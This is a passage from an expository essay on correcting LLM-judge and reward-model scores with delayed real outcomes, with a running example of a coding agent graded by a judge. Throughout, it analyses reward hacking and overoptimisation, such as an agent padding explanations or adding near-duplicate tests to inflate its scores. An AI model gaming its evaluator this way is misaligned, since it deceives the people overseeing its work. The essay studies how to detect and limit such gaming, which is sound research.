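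Maps also change decisions when groups of work need different amounts of shrinkage. Suppose true quality has mean 0 and variance 1 in both application code and configuration files, but the judge's noise variance is 0.25 for application code and 4 for configuration files. The shrinkage factors are then 0.8 and 0.2. An application change that scores 2 has an expected true quality of 1.6, and a configuration change that scores 3 has an expected true quality of 0.6. Each map is increasing, so the order within each group stays the same, but the configuration change now ranks below the application change despite its higher raw score.

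A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the same point with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The labels on the other nine contain a random error, the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of these nine boxes actually holds 45 coins. Someone who chose by the labels would take the box marked 60 and get five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds. Denrell and Liu (2012), cited by another reader in a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, found that the top performer can predictably be the wrong choice when reliability varies enough between options.

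With many small groups, the team will have too few labels to fit a separate map for each. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses a similar problem in sets of experiments. Its model gives all the experiments a common prior but lets the amount of shrinkage vary between them, so each estimate also uses information from the others.

The right map from score to quality is sometimes not increasing. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, quality has a variance of 1 and the noise is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A score of 12 then implies a quality of about 2, and a score of −7 a quality of about 3, so the lower score belongs to the better item. A Bayesian estimate removes nearly all the noise, but this improves selection only modestly. The highest raw score among 100 items belongs to the best of the 50 or so with +10 noise, whose expected quality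 is about 2.25, compared with 2.51 for the best of all 100. Isotonic regression would miss this gain because it only considers non-decreasing maps.

### Noise in the labels

Outcomes contain luck as well, because people sometimes revert good changes and leave bad ones alone. Luck that is unrelated to the score doesn't bias the map, but it makes the map less certain. With 100 labels that record V exactly, the estimate of k in the example has a standard error of about 0.05. If the outcomes contain random error with a variance of 4, the standard error rises to about 0.15, and the forecast for a winner that scores 3.55 is uncertain by about 0.5 in either direction.

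This does little harm until someone selects on the result. Suppose the team tries five coding agents, collects 25 outcomes for each, fits a separate map per agent, and keeps the agent with the highest predicted survival. If every agent's changes survive 80% of the time, each estimate has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and the highest of the five estimates will average about 89%. The extra nine points come from selecting on noise in the correction. Refitting every week on 25 new labels has a similar effect, because the threshold for merging varies by chance and the team merges most freely in the weeks when the map overestimates survival.

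Reusing one set of labels to choose among evaluators makes the problem worse. A team might write 20 instructions for its judge, test them all on the same 100 labelled changes, and keep the most accurate. If the judge were right 70% of the time with each instruction, and its errors were independent from one instruction to the next, the best instruction would score about 79%. In practice the judge tends to get the same changes wrong under different instructions, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

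Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect when language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. Every round used the same test items, and another 600 were held out as a check. With 16 test items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the held-out items. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most new versions were harmful, and only 4% to 39% were real improvements.

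Shrinkage worked well as a correction to the reported advantage of each round's winner. In one analysis with 16 items, the measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average, and multiplying it by an estimated reliability brought it within 0.6 points of the held-out value. Hu and Tang also derived a rule for adoption. If new versions have an average true effect of μ, the system should adopt one only if its measured gain exceeds

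−μ × (noise variance / variance of true effects).

If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by two points, and the noise variance is three times the variance of the true effects, a rewrite needs a measured gain of more than six points before it can be expected to improve accuracy. This threshold follows from the same shrinkage as before, except that the estimate now shrinks towards an average that is harmful.

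Over whole runs, however, the calibrated rules did not produce better instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher. One possible reason is that the current version was selected partly through luck on those same items, so its inflated score already made it harder for later candidates to replace it. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not isolate the cause. They recommend scoring the starting and final versions on items that were not used for selection. With 64 such items, the average bias disappears, though a single estimate is still off by about six points.

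Setting labels aside in this way is a drawback when each takes 30 days to arrive. Cross-fitting uses each part of the data in turn to choose an option and the rest to estimate its value, so no label is permanently set aside. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares ways to correct the estimated value of a chosen option and finds that cross-fitting performs best when the options are similar, which is when the curse is strongest. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a resampling correction to the top scores on language model leaderboards.

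The team can also keep all its judges instead of choosing among them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared full panels of LLM judges with panels of only the five best. Without calibration, dropping weak judges could improve the results. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks. Using only the top five increased the error by 19% to 123% on a measure that penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The absolute differences were small, and dropping weak judges still improved plain accuracy. Weak judges seem to help because their disagreement shows which items are difficult.

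### Errors with heavy tails

When noise is normally distributed, a very high score usually reflects both good work and an error in its favor. This changes if the judge occasionally makes an enormous error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough that when the sum of two quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. If the noise has a much heavier tail than quality does, the highest scores come almost entirely from noise.

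*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about the average quality of accepted work as the score required for acceptance rises without limit. Both assume that the error in the score is independent of quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average falls back to that of all work.

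In the best-of-100 example, a rough imitation of a heavy tail is a judge with a 1% chance of misreading each change so badly that it adds 10 to the score. The probability that at least one of the 100 changes gets this boost is 63%, and a change that gets it will almost certainly win. The winner's expected value drops from 1.77 to about 0.8, even though 99% of the scores are as good as before.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a case where the goal, here the true quality of the work, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score adds an independent error that follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection becomes stricter, the expected quality of the selected work first rises, then falls sharply back to its average without selection. Among the top scorers, higher scores go with worse work. Poor work needs a larger error than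 good work to pass a high bar, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error is expected to exceed it. Poor work that passes therefore tends to pass by more.

In this setting, strict selection can do worse than mild selection, but never worse than choosing at random. As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. Even at a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%, and selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict for other distributions. In one of their simulations, the goal also had a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error, and the decline began only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure tracks it very closely at the extreme.

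Selection can do worse than chance when the size of the error depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors are most likely for poor work, and strict selection drives the goal to its lowest possible value. A judge might behave like this if it made its worst mistakes on huge, tangled changes it cannot follow.

Recalibration can reveal such a loss, since the outcomes of the top-scoring changes will be no better than average. If the map must be increasing, it can only level off at the top, which leaves the suspicious changes at best tied with good ones. A map that is allowed to fall at high scores would predict an average outcome for the misread change that scored 10 and a better one for the change that scored 3.5, and the team would recover most of what it had lost. But a random sample of 100 labels would contain only about one misread change, which is too few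 to justify letting the map fall. A real heavy tail also has no clear gap between the scores of the misread changes and the good ones.

There is little direct evidence on how heavy the tails of evaluators' errors are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for text written by a language model looked approximately normal. For random strings of tokens, one model's rewards also looked normal and the other's were ambiguous. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and they did not rule out heavier tails in future systems. In their theory, capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case. The team's judge is capped at 100, so its errors cannot grow without limit. It can still give undeserved scores of 100, and if these outnumber the deserved ones, choosing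 from the very top is little better than choosing at random.

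## Extremal error, or work unlike the calibration data

Random noise in the judge's scores behaves the same way across the whole range, so the team can use labels from ordinary changes to decide how far to shrink a very high score. Those labels are not a reliable guide to extremal error. Once the team trains its agent on the scores, the agent produces changes that were rare before, and the old relation between score and survival may not hold for them. Recalibration can repair the error only if some outcome labels come from this new kind of work.

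### A score that stops helping at 8

Suppose the judge scores changes from 0 to 10. Up to a score of 8, changes with higher scores survive more often. Changes that score above 8 mostly do so by adding hundreds of near-duplicate tests. These slow every build until a colleague reverts the change, so survival falls. The table compares the true survival rates with two isotonic maps, which can never fall as the score rises. It assumes that each score has the same number of labels and that labelled changes survive at exactly the true rates.

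| Score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True survival rate | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Map with labels up to 8 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Map with labels up to 10 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The team fitted the first map on its old agent, whose changes never scored above 8. The map stays flat beyond its last data point, so it predicts that 80% of changes scoring 9 or 10 will survive. The team then trains a new agent on the scores. Half of its changes score 9 and half score 10, but only 50% of them survive. More labels from the old agent would not change the prediction. An audit would expose the error, as one did for the deliberately unhelpful policy in the Arena experiment, but it would take 30 days.

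Suppose the team waits and adds labels for changes that score 9 and 10. Because survival falls at the high scores, isotonic regression pools scores 7 to 10 and gives them all the same prediction. The new map still overrates the new agent by 12.5 percentage points, and it now underrates changes that score 8 by 17.5 points. A team that requires a predicted survival of 70% would merge nothing, even though changes that score 7 or 8 do survive at least 70% of the time. Doubling the number of labels at 9 and 10 extends the pooled range down to 6, with a prediction of 59% throughout.

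A map that can fall as well as rise would correctly rank the 8s highest. It needs more labels, because it must estimate each score's average from that score's data alone. To have an 80% chance of telling a survival rate of 80% from one of 60%, the team needs about 80 labels at each of the two scores. Even then, the map can only steer the team away from all the 10s, including the four in ten that are good changes. Separating the good 10s from the bad ones requires either another feature, such as the number of tests, or a retrained evaluator.

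### Optimising against a fixed evaluator

Gao and colleagues produced the standard picture of this failure in 2022. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters, used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, and then optimised a language model against each of these. The small model's reward kept climbing, while the true reward, meaning the large model's, first rose and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of n answers, the true reward followed

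R = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are fitted constants. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in units called nats how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and hence the β term, mainly to extremal error. On their reading, regressional error only lowers α, the rate of the initial rise.

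Picking the best of 16 answers moves a policy to a divergence of 1.8 nats from where it started. Reinforcement learning moves it much further for a similar effect, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under the two methods.

Recent LLM judges have the same problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges on a 32-billion-parameter evaluator's verdicts about short stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. One 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasons before giving its verdict, agreed with the large evaluator on about 83% of pairs of human-written stories. The story-writing model trained with this judge reached an Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise wins) of 803 under the large evaluator, then fell to 501. A model trained for just as long with the off-the-shelf version of the judge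 scored 542.

Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the human-written stories, yet they led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The large evaluator also answers without reasoning, which may favour these judges, and a small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The result still counts against choosing a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled work. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models trained on the outputs of other language models, one weaker and one stronger. These reward models improved on validation data of the same kind but did not improve performance on the task itself.

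### More labels of the same kind

With unlimited labels for the old agent's changes, the team could fit the best evaluator of its type for those changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this evaluator is generally not the best one for what an optimised policy produces, and that the difference does not shrink as labels accumulate. The difference arises because the evaluator is too simple to match the true relation everywhere, so fitting it sacrifices accuracy where labels are rare.

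Their remedy is to reweight the old labels, counting each one in proportion to how much more often the new policy would produce that answer than the old policy did. This improved the trained models in summarisation and chatbot experiments without any new labels. It requires that the old policy could have produced any answer the new one might, which is always true of language models in theory because they give every possible text some probability.

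The old agent's data may contain very little work like the new agent's. Suppose one in 500 of the old agent's changes scored 10, and half of the new agent's did. Each label on an old change that scored 10 would have to count 250 times, and a random sample of 100 old changes has an 82% chance of containing no 10s. Landesberg and Narayan ran into this problem when their reweighted answers ranked policies no better than chance. Ackermann and colleagues' policies probably stayed closer to their starting point, because training penalised divergence from it.

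A few labels at the edge of the calibration data can even do harm, because optimisation favours whatever the evaluator scores highest. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options, where the first is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Because raters sometimes err, the third option has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the standard fitting method rates it infinitely better than the first, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses a worthless option. The paper's fix moves each label towards the model's own prediction during training, so that rarely compared options have little influence.

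How much optimisation a fixed set of labels can support is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, answers have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy can be at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the divergence in nats, M the number of labelled comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond K = log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting policy no longer raises the limit, because the labels contain no information about which of the remaining answers are good.

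Even with p = 1, the most generous case, 1,000 comparisons support 7.6 nats and a million support 14.5, so a thousand times as many labels raises the largest possible gain by only 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The limit assumes that whoever picks the comparisons has no information about which answers are good, and it does not cover an operator who labels the policy's new outputs as the policy changes.

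### Four rounds of retraining

Updating the evaluator as the policy changes is an established practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed repeated rounds in which people compare the newest policy's answers and developers retrain the reward model on the results. These rounds were meant to yield labels at the top of the score range, where the reward model was least reliable. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

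For this procedure, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the optimisation into k rounds raises the final true reward by β × d × log(k), provided that α and β stay the same in every round and distances add across rounds. Going from one round to four adds 1.39 × β × d, and going from four to eight adds half that, 0.69 × β × d. The α term does not change. Refitting should therefore reduce the loss of quality from extremal error but not from regressional error. If so, the thesis needs qualifying, because it understates how much retraining on new outcomes helps with extremal error.

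Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a policy on a reward model.) Their policy was a small language model with 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a reward model with 7 billion simulated the human labels. In each round:

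1. The current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. The 7-billion-parameter model marked the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a fresh reward model on these labels, with or without those of earlier rounds.
4. They trained the policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps, and measured the true reward on 2,000 other instructions along the way.

In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, the reward stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever way the researchers combined the data. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

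Training each reward model on the pooled labels of all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Pooling also adds data, which is known to reduce over-optimisation, and a mixed sample of constant size did less well. But the source of the labels mattered too, because training on only the latest round's labels still prevented the collapse, even though the fourth reward model had no more labels than the first.

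Averaging the reward models' outputs or weights gave no clear advantage over using the newest model. By the fourth round with the larger reward models, averaging the outputs or taking the lowest output performed nearly as well as pooling the data.

The repair was incomplete, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds. For most methods, gains flattened after three rounds, in a roughly logarithmic pattern. In every round, the distribution of the reward model's scores diverged again from that of the true rewards once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

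The results also depended heavily on where the policy began each round. Resetting it to the original model every time worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true reward no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but did not rescue the runs that had gone most wrong. Correcting the evaluator does not by itself undo what a policy learned from the faulty one. The software team would therefore have to retrain the agent from an earlier version and lose any real progress it had made since.

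These are the best results for outcome-based correction of extremal error, but they come from favourable conditions. The labels arrived immediately, from a fixed model whose verdicts defined true reward. The experiment therefore covers only the gap between the score and the outcome measure.

Retraining on a policy's own output can also entrench an error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) simulates a policy that searches a ten-dimensional space for a narrow peak of true utility, while a small neural network learns the reward from the policy's latest 50 samples. The policy approached the peak and then drifted away, despite constant retraining with correct labels. The drift was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true utility. The isotonic map in the example above couldn't represent the true utility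 either, which is why it failed even with labels at 9 and 10. Using only the latest 50 samples may have contributed too, since pooling worked well for Wolf and colleagues.

Gauthier and colleagues corrected the policy's reward to account for how its outputs affect the next reward model. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the correction won 63% of the decided comparisons against ordinary retraining when it used true preferences, and 55% in a version that an operator could use without knowing those preferences.

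### Newer agents and unfamiliar tasks

Work can differ from the calibration data even when nobody has optimised it against the evaluator, for example when the software team switches to a newer agent. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied judges that have to pick the correct one of two answers to a problem. They trained three language models as judges, each with three methods, on the answers of older models that solve 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, then tested the nine judges on the answers of newer models that solve 42% to 50%.

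All nine judges were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining them from scratch on newer answers improved accuracy on those answers for all nine, by up to 7.6 points. Part of the original drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to detect. But eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on the older ones, so unfamiliarity must also reduce accuracy.

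Grading older work was less of a problem. On old answers, judges trained on new ones ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on old ones. A team that changes agents can therefore usually let the new judge grade both old and new answers. Continuing to train the old judge on new answers was a good compromise. It closed nearly all of the gap with retraining from scratch for two of the three models, and about half of it for the third.

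Judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training than on new answers to familiar questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10 points. The team's evaluator may therefore be less reliable when the agent starts on a part of the program that no labelled change has touched, even though the agent is the same.

These losses are much smaller than the collapse in Wolf and colleagues' first round. One likely reason is that no one had trained the newer models to score well with these particular judges.

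### When the outcome arrives late

In all of these experiments, the repair came after the policy had produced the unfamiliar work. Labels for changes that scored 9 or 10 exist only because someone merged those changes, so the operator can correct the evaluator's errors at those scores only after some of the merged changes have failed.

Errors on unfamiliar work are often tolerable if retraining corrects them. Paul Christiano argues in *Low-stakes alignment* that a system may behave badly for a while after its inputs change, but that retraining on the new data will eventually adapt it. If no single decision matters much, the total harm in the meantime is small. Christiano adds that such guarantees are usually out of reach for neural networks, though the argument is plausible where outcomes are known quickly and failures do little harm. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a design for placing advertisements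 in a language model's answers, relies on repeated retraining. It deploys the current model, collects users' reactions, refits the predictor and then updates the model, because a fixed predictor would go out of date as the model changed.

The software team is in a worse position. Suppose it merges 200 of the new agent's changes a month, expecting 80% to survive when only 50% will. Before the first full set of 30-day outcomes is in, it will have merged 60 more changes that will be reverted than it expected. It might notice sooner, since some reversions come within days. Four rounds of retraining like those of Wolf and colleagues would take at least four months, and the agent would move to new kinds of work during each round.

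The argument from low stakes fails if one bad change can destroy customer data. If one change in 1,000 does so, a sample of 100 labels has a 90% chance of containing no example, and the map will treat such changes as safe. The team would get the first label that could correct the map only after a change had destroyed data. It therefore needs a safeguard that works before the outcome, such as a limit on how far the agent may depart from familiar work, or human review of changes unlike any with a known outcome.

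Long delays cause a similar problem even when each failure does little harm. Suppose the team's outcome measure were whether code is still easy to maintain after three years. At 200 changes a month, the team would merge 7,200 changes before the first results came in. It would probably have replaced the agent several times by then, so the labels would describe the work of an agent it no longer uses.

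## Causal error, or features that accompany good outcomes without causing them

Retraining on an agent's newest work reduces extremal error because it supplies labels where the evaluator had none. Causal error can remain even when the operator has plenty of labels for that work. Outcome records show which features accompany good outcomes but not the effect of changing one of those features alone, and an agent in training will change whatever raises its score.

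### Padding every answer by 4

A small model of Gao and colleagues' example, in which informative answers tend to be long, shows how far recalibration helps. Let informativeness drive both the length of an answer and its outcome:

length = informativeness + other influences on length,

outcome = informativeness + other influences on the outcome.

Informativeness, which nobody records, and the two sets of other influences are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

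For ordinary answers, length is another noisy score, and the arithmetic is the same as for the best of 100 code changes. An operator who regresses outcome on length gets a slope of 0.5, and the fitted line correctly predicts the outcome of even the longest answer.

Now a developer instructs the policy to pad every answer by 4 units. The predicted outcome rises by 2, but the real outcome does not change. The operator notices, collects new outcomes and refits the line.

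| Answers used for fitting | Fitted line | Predicted gain from 4 more units of padding | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | 0.5 × length | 2 | 0 |
| Padded by 4 | 0.5 × length − 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.17 × length − 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

Refitting on only the padded answers lowers the line by 2, which corrects the average score. The slope stays at 0.5, because all the answers received the same padding and the longer ones are still more informative. The old line would fail a test of the mean residual and the new one would pass, but padding an answer would still raise its score by as much as before.

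Pooling padded and unpadded answers works better. Padding half of the answers adds 4 to the variance of length but doesn't change its covariance with the outcome, so the slope falls to 1/6. The forecast is weaker, though, because length explains only 8% of the variation in outcomes among the pooled answers, compared with 25% among unpadded answers.

Part of this improvement comes from forcing the map to be a straight line. About 98% of the answers in the mixture with a length of exactly 4 are padded, so a flexible map would predict an outcome near 0 at that length. Beyond it, the prediction would again rise by about 0.5 per unit, so a policy that padded by 8 instead of 4 would gain almost 2 in predicted outcome.

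A more direct measure of informativeness also helps, even without padded answers in the data. Suppose a judge reads the content and reports informativeness with an error variance of 0.1. In a regression on both the judge's report and length, the weight on length falls to 1/12, so padding by 4 raises the score by only 0.33. The weight reaches zero only if the judge is perfect, and this calculation assumes that padding doesn't change the judge's report. Adding length to a two-stage calibration map has the same limitation, because the map is fitted to the relationship between length and outcome before anyone padded.

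The example largely settles whether causal error behaves like regressional error. Gao and colleagues expect that it does, and they are right when the map is used to choose among existing answers. The same map is wrong once someone intervenes in how the policy writes its answers, as Manheim and Garrabrant's account implies. Training a policy on the map might reinforce informative answers that happen to be long, or it might simply teach the policy to pad, which is probably easier to learn.

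*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) distinguishes causal features, which affect the outcome, from correlative features, which are only associated with some unobserved cause of it. When people raise a correlative feature, their outcome stays the same, so the relation between feature and outcome changes. When they raise a causal feature that is unrelated to the unobserved causes, the relation stays the same and only the mix of cases changes, so labels from the new mix are enough to correct the map, as with extremal error. An operator could restrict the map to causal features, but would first have to know which features are causal, and would lose the information that correlative features carry about the unobserved causes.

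### Incentives require causal knowledge

Suppose a software company screens job applicants with a classifier that counts their open-source contributions. Skilled engineers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. The company's records could look the same in both cases, but only in the second would applicants who contribute more to pass the screen become better engineers. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) use this example in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They define a scoring rule as incentivising improvement if the average outcome is higher after people respond to the rule than before, and as incentivising gaming otherwise.

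They then prove that any general procedure for designing rules that incentivise improvement could also be used to discover causes. Suppose an investigator knows which variables are directly linked but not which way the influence runs. For each link, the investigator can do the following:

1. Take the two linked variables, A and B, and treat B as the outcome.
2. Set the costs so that people can afford to change only A.
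3. Ask the procedure for a scoring rule that would improve B.
4. If the procedure returns a rule, A causes B. If it reports that no such rule exists, B causes A.

One query per link reveals the whole causal structure. Observational records generally cannot reveal it, so the procedure must have obtained causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect. This holds for a broad class of models, but not all. For example, if the effect is the cause multiplied by noise that averages zero, changing the cause does not change the effect's average.

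Good incentives are still possible under the theorem. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not hardness results, and an experiment or knowledge of the subject can supply what the records lack. A particular classifier can also create good incentives by luck. In one of their examples, the classifier uses only an effect of the outcome, but people still improve because changing that effect together with a real cause is easier for them than changing the effect alone.

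Something similar could happen in the software team. A human programmer rewarded for long explanations might have to study the code more closely to find something to write, and might fix a bug along the way. But a language model can easily write another 500 words without studying the code. To predict what a rule will do, the team therefore has to know both what makes code last and which features the agent can easily change.

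### When ordinary retraining finds the causes

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence against the thesis on this point. It shows that people's responses to a score can reveal which features matter, and that an operator can learn from those responses just by continuing to refit.

University admissions provide an example. Past records show that good school grades predict success at university, and so does the make of car in which an applicant's parents arrive on visiting day. If the university gives weight to cars, applicants rent expensive ones. The link between cars and later success then weakens, so the university gives cars less weight when it next refits its model. Giving weight to grades leads applicants to study harder, which also improves their later results, so grades keep their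 weight.

In the formal model, an operator publishes a linear scoring formula. Each person who arrives has limited resources and uses them to change whichever feature raises the score most per unit of resources. The operator then observes the changed features and the real outcome, and periodically refits the formula by least squares on all the data so far. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the weights on the features people have changed converge to their true effects. With a suitable rule for choosing between formulas that fit equally well, people eventually change every feature, and the operator learns all the effects. Gaming declines as features that don't affect the outcome lose their weight.

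In this case, outcome-based retraining repairs a causal error without a planned experiment. The repair depends on several conditions, and the padding example does not meet the most important one.

- *No hidden common cause.* The outcome must be a weighted sum of recorded features plus noise that averages zero whatever values the features take. In the padding example informativeness is unrecorded and drives both length and outcome, which is why pooling left a slope of 0.17 instead of 0.
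- *A known starting point.* The operator knows the average of each feature before anyone responded and fits a formula without a free constant. In the padding example, this would reduce the slope on padded answers alone from 0.5 to about 0.06, because the fit would take into account that the answers had grown longer and the outcomes had not improved.
- *Separate changes.* Each person changes one feature, and changing it does not alter the others. The proof extends to combined changes as long as the features do not move in perfect step.
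- *Enough variation.* The operator learns nothing reliable about a feature that nobody changes if it has always moved together with others.
- *Real changes and an honest outcome.* Studying for an exam counts, but cheating does not. A cheat raises the recorded grade without learning anything, so the outcomes would make even a useful feature look worthless.

The first condition also limits what the responses add. If no hidden cause exists and the features are not perfectly correlated, regression on records unaffected by the responses would eventually recover the true effects. The responses help most where two features have always moved together, as grades and cars would in an extreme version of the example.

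Even a simple case can lack the variation that recalibration needs. Suppose the outcome depends on two features with true effects of 1 and 2, everyone starts with both at zero, and the first formula happens to give more weight to the weaker feature, so everyone invests in that one. Refitting correctly estimates its effect as 1, but the data contain no information about the other feature. A common tie-breaking rule, which picks the smallest weights that fit the data, sets the other weight to 0, so nobody ever invests in the feature with twice the effect. Bechavod and colleagues propose deliberately giving large weights to untried features, which comes close to running an experiment.

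The software team only partly meets these conditions. It records real outcomes and could retrain its agent and its judge repeatedly. But much of what makes code last is not recorded, and training a language model tends to change many features at once, so explanations may become longer, more confident and better organised in the same round. Retraining would probably reduce the reward for padding without removing it.

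### Better scores and worse outcomes

Padding in the example is useless but harmless, whereas a well-known medical case of the same error caused harm. People who survive a heart attack and then have frequent premature beats in the lower chambers of the heart are at greater risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether such drugs also prevented deaths.

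According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 75% of them, found one that suppressed the beats. They then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, as summarised in the medical digest Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

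Every patient in this comparison had already responded well by the measure that doctors were using. A calibration map from premature beats to survival, fitted on untreated patients, would have predicted that the drugs saved lives. Outcome labels from treated patients alone would have corrected the forecast to a death rate of 7.7%, but doctors needed the placebo group to tell whether the drugs helped or harmed. The software team has the same difficulty when it audits a new agent. It learns how often the agent's changes survive, but not whether the instruction to write longer explanations affected that rate.

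Statisticians call this kind of result a surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a measure that stands in for an outcome that is slower or harder to observe. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defines the paradox strictly, as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The heart trial fits a looser definition, in which the surrogate only has to predict the outcome, because the trial did not show that suppressing the beats does any good in itself.

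The paradox can arise without any toxic side effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change to an online service that greatly increases use among people who would never have cancelled but slightly reduces it among people who were about to. Total use rises, but more people cancel. For the software team, suppose a new instruction raises the judge's score by 10 points on the easy 80% of changes, which survive anyway. On the hard 20%, the score falls by 5 points and survival falls by 20 percentage points. The average score then rises by 7 points, while overall survival falls by 4 percentage points.

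Such reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product development. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them did not consider opposite short-run and long-run effects a common problem, and they thought the published literature exaggerates it because reversals make interesting stories. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and had not found one.

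The listed exceptions include changes to signals of content quality. When Facebook switched off some quality terms in its ranking for a random group of users, these users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent another group only the most relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. These exceptions resemble training an agent on a judge more closely than typical product changes do, because a product team usually tries changes it believes are good, whereas training reinforces anything that raises the score.

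### What randomised experiments add

Economists have a standard method for predicting slow outcomes from quick measures, the surrogate index. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that records the treatment and several short-term measures but ends before the long-term outcome arrives. The other consists of older records that contain the short-term measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. The older records yield a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures, and the investigator applies it to both arms of the experiment. In the linear case,

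predicted long-term effect = sum over the measures of (effect of the treatment on the measure × weight of the measure in the older records).

The calibration map f is a surrogate index that uses the judge's score as a short-term measure, and Landesberg and Narayan describe their procedure this way.

The prediction is correct if three assumptions hold. The treatment must be assigned at random, or as good as at random after adjusting for recorded differences between the groups. Once the short-term measures are known, also knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of the outcome (the surrogacy assumption). And the relation between the short-term measures and the outcome must be the same in both sets of data.

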